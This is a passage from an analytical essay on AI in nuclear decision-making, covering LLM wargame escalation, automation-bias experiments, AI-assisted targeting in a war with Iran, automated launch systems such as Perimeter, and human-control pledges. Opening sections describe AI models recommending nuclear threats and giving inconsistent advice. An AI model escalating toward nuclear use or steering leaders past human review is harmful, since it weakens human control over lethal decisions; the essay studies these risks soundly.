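Inconsistent answers create another problem, because two officers could get different advice from the same model and each tell the president that the analysis supports his view. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked the same question, and two officers each ask it once, there is a 32 per cent chance that only one of them gets that recommendation.

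Planners may also use a model to predict what an enemy will do. A model that overstates the enemy's readiness to use nuclear weapons could discourage a government from launching a conventional attack, but it could also give a government that fears a surprise attack a reason to strike first. This makes the benchmark's high figures for North Korea worrying, because an American analyst is more likely to use a model to predict what North Korea will do than to advise its leaders.

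### What a fair test would need

The most important addition to these simulations would be human players with the same rules, briefings and time limits as the models. Some could be students and others officers or former officials. Their decisions wouldn't carry real consequences either, but comparing them with the models' decisions would show how much of the escalation comes from the game rather than from the models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, instead compares models' actions with how states behaved in real territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Those disputes had real stakes, but the leaders involved had different information and options from the models.

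The rules should also give nuclear use realistic consequences, including the deaths of a player's own citizens, and let both sides gain from a settlement. Researchers could isolate the effect of a deadline by running the same story with and without one. They should report the models' original choices separately from any changes caused by accidents.

They would also need many more games. If nuclear use occurred in 10 per cent of games under one set of rules and 20 per cent under another, researchers would need about 200 games under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, changing the order of the options and varying the country. Touchent's results are a reason to vary the language too.

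Researchers should test the system an armed force actually uses, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that these could make it behave differently from the basic models they studied. Researchers could also randomly give some human teams the model's advice and others none, then compare what the teams decide. That would test the model's effect on the decision, which none of these studies measured.

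## Whether commanders rely too much on machine advice

Researchers have tested how readily people act on a machine's bad recommendations, mostly using simpler tools than LLMs, such as software that labels an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The results give only limited support to the common fear that soldiers will do whatever a computer recommends.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus because the software labels it a missile launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm. For example, an officer choosing targets might never ask whether a launcher carries nuclear warheads if the software doesn't flag that possibility.

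The opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. In an early paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people lost confidence in a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these accidents partly to an error in the automated identification system and to the operators' practice of leaving it on automatic settings.

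In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of aversion to machine advice, because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending, so some of them may have misread the system rather than distrusted it.

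Whether people trust a machine's advice too much or too little depends on the tool, the task and the user. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a tool that is nearly always right have little reason to check it and get little practice at catching its mistakes. Time pressure also makes over-reliance more likely. Distrust is more common after a visible failure, among people who are confident in their own ability, and when the stakes are high.

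### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

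People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same is true of leaders, a president who has used a chatbot a few times may be easier to mislead than one who has never used one.

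The survey shows how readily people follow an AI, but it doesn't establish whether they rely on it too much, because changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

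| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. As sensible users should, they also changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested source as from one still in testing, and whether the source was human or AI made little difference. The cadets did better in the practice rounds, so they needed less help, but the gap between them and the public remained when the researchers allowed for this. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public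 did, by which time many people had seen chatbots make mistakes.

The last row of the table is probably weaker evidence of distrust than it looks. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice may have had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it.

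The test also measured only errors of commission. Participants always answered before receiving the advice, so the test couldn't show whether they would have stopped checking for themselves if the AI's advice had come first.

### Experiments on strike decisions

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran a test closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The three found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this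 is a single study with clear limitations.

When participants saw more detailed information behind the recommendation, the gap between human and machine disappeared. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), concludes that such explanations promote more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's advice. But an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve a strike is an improvement only if the AI is right. Officers who trust human analysts more than software can also still trust the software too much.

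Individual scepticism may matter little if the organisation has already decided how much to trust the machine, because a sceptical junior officer who follows that decision will still pass on the machine's mistakes. Early reports on Israel's war in Gaza said that operators had only seconds to check each target suggested by Lavender, a system that searches for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept.

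In another experiment, neither correct nor incorrect AI advice had a measurable effect on decisions to shoot, apparently because the participants trusted their own eyes. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some videos carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It is also a poor guide to nuclear decisions, because a president can't see firsthand whether missiles are coming.

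In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts, about using AI in strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers' trust depended on a specific combination of technical, operational and oversight factors. This suggests that they wouldn't trust such a system unconditionally, but people don't always act in a crisis as they say they would in a survey.

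### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

People can catch a warning system's mistake by checking directly with its sensor sites, as American officers did during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Scott Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) how data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, learned that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the warning within minutes. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, without the president.

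The computers had processed the training data correctly, and nothing in the data marked it as an exercise. The officers knew that the sensors would also detect a real attack, so they could check the conclusion against evidence that hadn't passed through the faulty part of the system.

Stanislav Petrov had less evidence that the alert was false in September 1983, mainly the small number of missiles reported and the newness of the Soviet warning system. He told the BBC in 2013 that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", while the operators of another sensor reported seeing no missiles. An attack was more plausible because relations with Washington were very bad and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov said he was never certain and put the odds at about 50-50. He also thought his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have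 reported an attack if they had been on duty.

Engineers could build some of what Petrov knew into a modern system, for example by programming it to treat a five-missile attack as unlikely. But a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership might have started with only a few missiles, so his inference was reasonable but could have been wrong.

We can't use these two cases to estimate how often people would wrongly believe a machine. If officers accepted one serious false alarm in ten, they would still have an 81 per cent chance of rejecting both of these. If they accepted one in three, the chance would be 44 per cent. The two incidents are also famous because somebody doubted the machine. And since there was no attack on either day, an officer who disbelieved every warning would have done just as well as Petrov, so we can't tell whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack.

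We also don't know what would have happened if the officers had believed the warnings. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. His report would have gone to commanders and political leaders, who might also have doubted the warnings.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The war with Iran is the largest known case of commanders using AI advice in combat. US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence. The system included Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays newspaper reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. The United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

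The US government ended its contracts with Anthropic just before the war, after the company refused to let the military use its tools for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. The military couldn't replace Claude immediately and was still using it in March. By June, Maven also included xAI's model Grok, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

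Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, disclosed this under oath. He also swore that Maven had enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. His statement supported a government brief in a lawsuit over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, so he had reason to stress how useful the technology was. He credits the strikes to Maven as a whole, which doesn't show that Grok helped choose any of the targets.

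A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each one depends on how many teams shared the work. If 100 teams had split it equally, each could have spent more than two hours per target. Ten teams would have had less than 15 minutes. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). *Beyond Targeting*, the paper that quotes him, also reports that an American army corps had earlier used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in 2003. An army that uses AI to save staff has fewer people who might notice an error. To judge whether human approval in Iran was more than a formality, we would need to know how long reviewers spent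 on each target, how many targets they rejected and how many they approved that turned out to be wrong. No public account gives these figures.

Even careful reviewers would miss some mistakes at this scale. If 5 per cent of 2,000 recommendations were wrong, and reviewers accepted wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did, about eight bad strikes would go ahead.

The attack on the school in Minab came on the first day, when the pace was fastest. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). He writes that media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon hasn't released the findings of its investigation. It would be automation bias if an officer dismissed a warning because the software still listed the building as a military site. But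 if an old map was the only cause, the same strike could have happened without AI.

Some former officials think the more serious error was to mistake speed for success. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. In Feldstein's account, users asked the systems for as many military targets as possible and largely got them, but nobody had asked the systems whether destroying those targets would win the war.

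Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on preventing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from assumptions nobody challenged. AI could speed up that kind of error. He thought checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Cooper takes a more favourable view of the campaign, saying that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The failure to end the war doesn't prove that commanders trusted AI too much. American generals in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, long before they had such software. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a former naval intelligence officer, argues that digital systems are only as good as the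 organisations that use them.

AI can widen a war even if people check every target properly. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the time to find and attack them. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, some of the extra targets could be launchers or command posts that also serve its nuclear forces.

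### Would these habits affect a nuclear decision?

There are good reasons to doubt that a president would rely too much on machine advice about using nuclear weapons. An analyst who reviews dozens of recommendations a day and finds nearly all of them correct may stop looking closely, but a president makes nuclear decisions too rarely to develop this habit. In a regional war, he may also have hours or days to decide. The Israeli experiments suggest that people become warier of machine advice when an action would kill many civilians.

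Suppose three of his advisers each have an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting a false assessment from an AI, the same rate as the cadets. If they judge it independently, the chance that all three accept it is about one in 1,750. But if they all read the same summary and take each other's agreement as confirmation, it could be close to one in 12.

The advisers' staff are also the most likely to have formed habits in conventional targeting. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that by the time a human formally authorises force, the system has already shaped how that person sees the decision. In January 2026, War on the Rocks distinguished this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. The more worrying case is when the workflow has removed some options before the commander knows there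 was a choice to make.

This makes the experiments less reassuring, because participants knew when advice came from a machine. A president's distrust of AI is no protection if the machine's advice reaches him in an ordinary-looking report, as it reached the officials in the case of the Chinese ship.

High stakes may not make a leader cautious about a missile warning. In the Israeli experiments, a participant who doubted the AI could decline to approve the strike. A president who believes missiles are on their way has minutes to decide and may think waiting is as dangerous as firing.

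Distrust of AI can also make a nuclear launch more likely, if a frightened leader overrules software that has classified a warning as false. Software that catches false alarms can prevent a launch only if the people deciding whether to launch believe it.

Habits from conventional targeting seem more likely to affect a nuclear decision through the leader's staff than through the leader. Patricia Brennan, the US Air Force officer who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis, argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Armed forces could test this by slipping false recommendations into exercises and counting how many their analysts catch. They could run the same test on the people who prepare a president's briefings, and include cases where the software left something out.

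## Whether states will keep the launch decision with humans

Few governments would let a computer start a nuclear war if they only wanted to avoid mistakes, but they may also want to frighten an opponent, and a nuclear threat is easier to believe when nobody can call it back. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep the launch decision with humans. Their promises differ in what they cover, and other states have almost no way to check them.

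### Why a leader might give up the choice

A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would usually leave the leader who made it far worse off.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a leader could make a nuclear threat more credible by handing the launch decision to a machine, because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to weigh them. They compare this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. In most other forms of brinkmanship, a person still has to choose to launch.

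Suppose a leader threatens a nuclear strike if an opponent intervenes to stop his invasion. The opponent values stopping the invasion at 50 and avoiding a strike at 1,000, so it will intervene if it puts the chance of a strike below 5 per cent. It will therefore intervene if it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the leader would carry out his threat, but not if it knows that a machine will launch the strike even if he changes his mind.

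The leader also takes a much bigger gamble. In the earlier brinkmanship example, standing firm made sense only if the chance of disaster was below 10 per cent. A machine that is certain to respond to an intervention is therefore worth turning on only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the opponent will back down. If the machine also has a 5 per cent chance of firing by mistake, he needs to be about 95 per cent sure.

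A leader who is gambling for resurrection might also be drawn to automation because his officers could refuse a nuclear order, or overthrow him for giving it, while a machine would carry it out. But he would still need engineers and officers to build the system and turn it on, and they could refuse.

### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, dates from the Cold War and may still be active in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it didn't, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption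 that the leaders were dead.

Perimeter therefore automated the decisions about whether an attack had happened and who should respond. It left the launch itself to the officer, who would have known little beyond the system's output. It did not use machine learning. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. In most accounts, it would also have fired communication rockets to carry the launch order to commanders in the field.

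Former Soviet officials told Nicholas Thompson, for a 2009 article in *Wired*, that Perimeter was meant to stop leaders from firing too soon. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have made Soviet threats more frightening. Perimeter is good evidence that a nuclear power will automate part of its retaliation, but not that it would automate a threat to get its way in a regional war.

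Perimeter's two conditions protected against false alarms. If the chance of a false explosion reading during a crisis was one in 1,000, the chance of losing the link was one in 100, and the two were independent, both would happen in only one in 100,000 crises. But in a conventional war, the enemy may well attack communications. If it had cut the link, a false explosion reading alone would transfer launch authority. The chance of a false transfer would then be 100 times higher, at one in 1,000, and only the officer could stop a launch.

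In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave a president too little time to respond before an attack crippled the command system. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance, so that an enemy could not hope to escape retaliation by striking quickly.

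The United States has less need to automate the launch decision than most nuclear powers, because its submarines could survive a first strike. Horowitz argues that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. States with small arsenals have more reason to be tempted by automation, especially if they fear an attack on their leaders like the one that killed Khamenei. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or officers under standing orders would launch the strike.

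### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs) to test whether automation makes a threat more effective. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the United Kingdom has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

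In the human version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the automated version, he also announces that AI will launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

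The first survey explicitly told participants whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that wording from the other two because a real system might include an override. Each member of the public read one version. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each MP read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from answers to the human one.

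| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

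The effects are modest. In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. But overall support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. Among the MPs, a nine-point drop amounts to ten or eleven people.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter article about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first of the three surveys found both effects. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. They may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that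 an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study did not test either explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

The wording of the threats may explain part of the effect. The human threat refers to NATO using missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, whereas the automated system would react to any NATO missile launch it detected, or even to the deployment of aircraft. That trigger is easier to set off, so people could reasonably have expected nuclear use to be more likely even if they thought Putin and the computer were equally likely to carry out the threat once it was triggered.

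### Malfunctions and bluffs

Schwartz and Horowitz stress that automating a nuclear threat would be extremely dangerous. A faulty automated flight-control system caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped erase about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes, faster than people could correct it. The market recovered, but nobody can undo a nuclear strike. Hackers could also interfere with a launch system to start a war between other states or to prevent retaliation.

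They suggest that fear of an accident might help the leader making the threat, because the target would want to end the crisis. But in the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of mistaken use by about 13 points if it didn't. Automation therefore didn't seem to make obeying Putin any safer relative to defying him. A threat works by making obedience safer than defiance, so a machine that might fire either way is a poor threat unless backing down gets it switched off.

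A leader could avoid the danger of a malfunction by falsely claiming to have such a system. In the earlier example, the opponent thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the leader would fire by choice, and a 5 per cent chance was enough to deter it. The claim would make up the difference if the opponent thought there was just over a 3 per cent chance that it was true. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue, without giving numbers, that the claim has to be only somewhat believable. A leader could support it with a test, a public announcement or a private message, or stay deliberately vague.

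But bluffing is much safer than automating, so an opponent should expect a bluff. Even a leader who built the system could keep a secret off switch, and the opponent would still have to judge the leader's resolve. In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, which removed this doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty about whether the system is on could make the threat less effective, so the real effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

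An automated launch system is most dangerous when it is real but the opponent thinks it is a bluff. Russia has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out. If NATO sent aircraft to Estonia because it assumed Russia was bluffing again, the system could start a nuclear launch that neither side wanted.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary included the same point. The two countries had never before taken such a step together on nuclear arms and AI. But they issued a statement rather than a treaty, with no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office two months later.

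In a 2022 paper, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. "Informing" could cover early warning and intelligence analysis, which the statement by Biden and Xi leaves out.

India told the UN in October 2026 that it supports the principle that humans should make the launch decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has not made this kind of pledge. Russia's lack of a pledge is more worrying than most states' because it has a history of nuclear threats and semi-automated launch systems.

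On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on the subject. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

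The UN General Assembly's official record shows 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained. India and Pakistan must have too, if "nuclear-weapon state" covers all nine nuclear-armed states and not just the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

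A nuclear-armed government could vote against the resolution and still mean to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Britain and France opposed it even though it mentions their own pledge with approval. A government could object that the resolution covers whole command systems as well as the launch decision, that it asks governments to publish their rules, or that it describes nuclear disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use.

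The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It objected that the text could lead to a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also voted against the resolution, but Britain and France did not. The resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

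States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for full human control. ETV Bharat reported in December 2026 that 75 states had called for it at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin had a chance to extend the 2024 pledge to Russia when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It was the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had all met. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that the three governments published similar versions of a joint declaration, in which they agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

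*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's other points as UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. None of the four points deals with AI or with who controls a launch. The Reuters article *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) mentions no such clause either.

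Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, though this may refer to their talks more generally. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither statement commits anyone to human control of nuclear weapons.

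The omission doesn't cancel what China and the United States said in 2024, and the promised dialogue could still cover the question. But the declaration gives no date for that dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

### What "human control" leaves open

A government can keep its promise in many ways. Each arrangement in the table includes a human who could stop a launch.

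| Arrangement | What the person knows | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A president reviews the evidence | Reports from separate sensors, and advisers who may disagree | No launch |
| A president reviews a summary | One assessment written by AI, with a recommended response | No launch |
| An officer in a bunker receives launch authority | Only what the automated system reports | No launch |
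| A president can cancel an automatic launch | A warning and a two-minute countdown | The missiles launch |

The statement by Biden and Xi clearly permits the first two arrangements. It probably permits the third, which resembles Perimeter, because the officer is human. A government could defend the last by arguing that the president decided to launch when he chose not to cancel. But if he was asleep or the message didn't reach him, the machine would have started the war.

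The British and French wording is stricter about the AI summary, because producing it could count as an action critical to informing the decision. But each government decides for itself what is critical and how much human involvement is enough. An analyst who approves hundreds of AI-sorted reports an hour is technically involved in all of them, but automation bias makes him less likely to catch an error.

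Human control over a launch depends as much on the power to refuse as on the information available. An officer who expects to be shot for disobedience has less control than one who is under orders to wait if he has doubts. A president may feel unable to refuse if his staff tell him that he has three minutes left and that every system gives the same answer.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into specific safeguards. They could agree, for example, that no weapon will launch unless a person acts, that this person will see sensor reports that no AI has summarised, and that any officer in the chain may halt the process to check a warning. A state that gave a human only a token role would find it much harder to meet these rules than to meet the current pledges.

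### Why other states can't easily check

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors can count. A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's declarations.

Software is easy to hide and change. An inspector who reads a launch program can't be sure that it is the one running on the real system, or that nobody will replace it after the inspection. A single setting could determine whether the system waits for human approval. No government would want to show a rival this code, because it could reveal how to disable the country's nuclear forces.

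A system built with machine learning is also hard to inspect, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training, which even its designers can't read like a list of rules. Inspectors could test it on simulated attacks, but it might behave differently in a real one.

Physical controls are easier to inspect. A government could show that a launch circuit works only when two people turn keys by hand. But inspectors would also have to rule out any other way to launch, and by one estimate the American command system alone has about 250 parts.

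Horowitz suggests more modest steps, such as regular talks, agreements on human involvement in early warning, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The last would be modelled on the Cold War deal that helped American and Soviet ships avoid clashes at sea. These steps wouldn't prove that a human controls the launch, but they could make it less likely that one side mistakes the other's malfunction for an attack.

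A pledge to keep humans in control of launch can discourage a leader from threatening automated launch, even if nobody can verify the pledge. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent with such a machine has to announce that it exists, which would publicly break the pledge. Russia has made no such pledge, so this would not restrain it. A pledge does much less to prevent a secret system like Perimeter, or the gradual spread of AI into the reports and recommendations that reach a leader.

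## How AI enters an estimate of the probability of nuclear use

To say how much AI changes the risk of nuclear use, we need a figure for the risk without AI. We can get one from the historical record, forecasters or betting markets, but their figures differ enormously.

### What the historical record allows

Suppose that since 1945 there have been 20 crises in which a leader might have used a nuclear weapon, and none did. If the risk in each crisis was p, the chance of getting through n crises without nuclear use was (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives an upper bound for p:

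1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 crises without nuclear use, the upper bound on the risk per crisis is about 14 per cent. If the risk were higher, the chance of no nuclear use in all 20 would have been less than one in twenty.

This is an upper limit, so it gives little indication of the most likely value. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate. It starts from the assumption that every risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, then adjusts for the record. After n crises without nuclear use, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), or about 4.5 per cent for 20 crises. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it implies a 50 per cent risk before the first crisis, and 20 cases are too few to remove its influence.

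Both formulas depend on which crises we count. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists six compilations of nuclear close calls. The shortest, by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, has three cases in which governments very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. The longest, a Future of Life Institute timeline, has 24 incidents that might have started a nuclear war by accident.

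| Number of crises | 95% upper bound per crisis | Laplace's estimate per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 12 | 22% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 24 | 12% | 3.8% |

A longer list makes each crisis look safer only because it includes more incidents that ended well, some of which may never have come close to nuclear use. The choice of list has less effect on the estimated risk per year, because a short list also makes such crises rarer. Tertrais's three cases average one every 24 years, so a 20 per cent risk in each gives about 0.8 per cent a year. The longest list has one incident every two and a half years, which gives about 1.5 per cent a year.

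Which past cases belong on the list also depends on the war. For an American war against Iran, the most relevant are wars between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons, such as Vietnam, while false alarms between Washington and Moscow are a poor guide.

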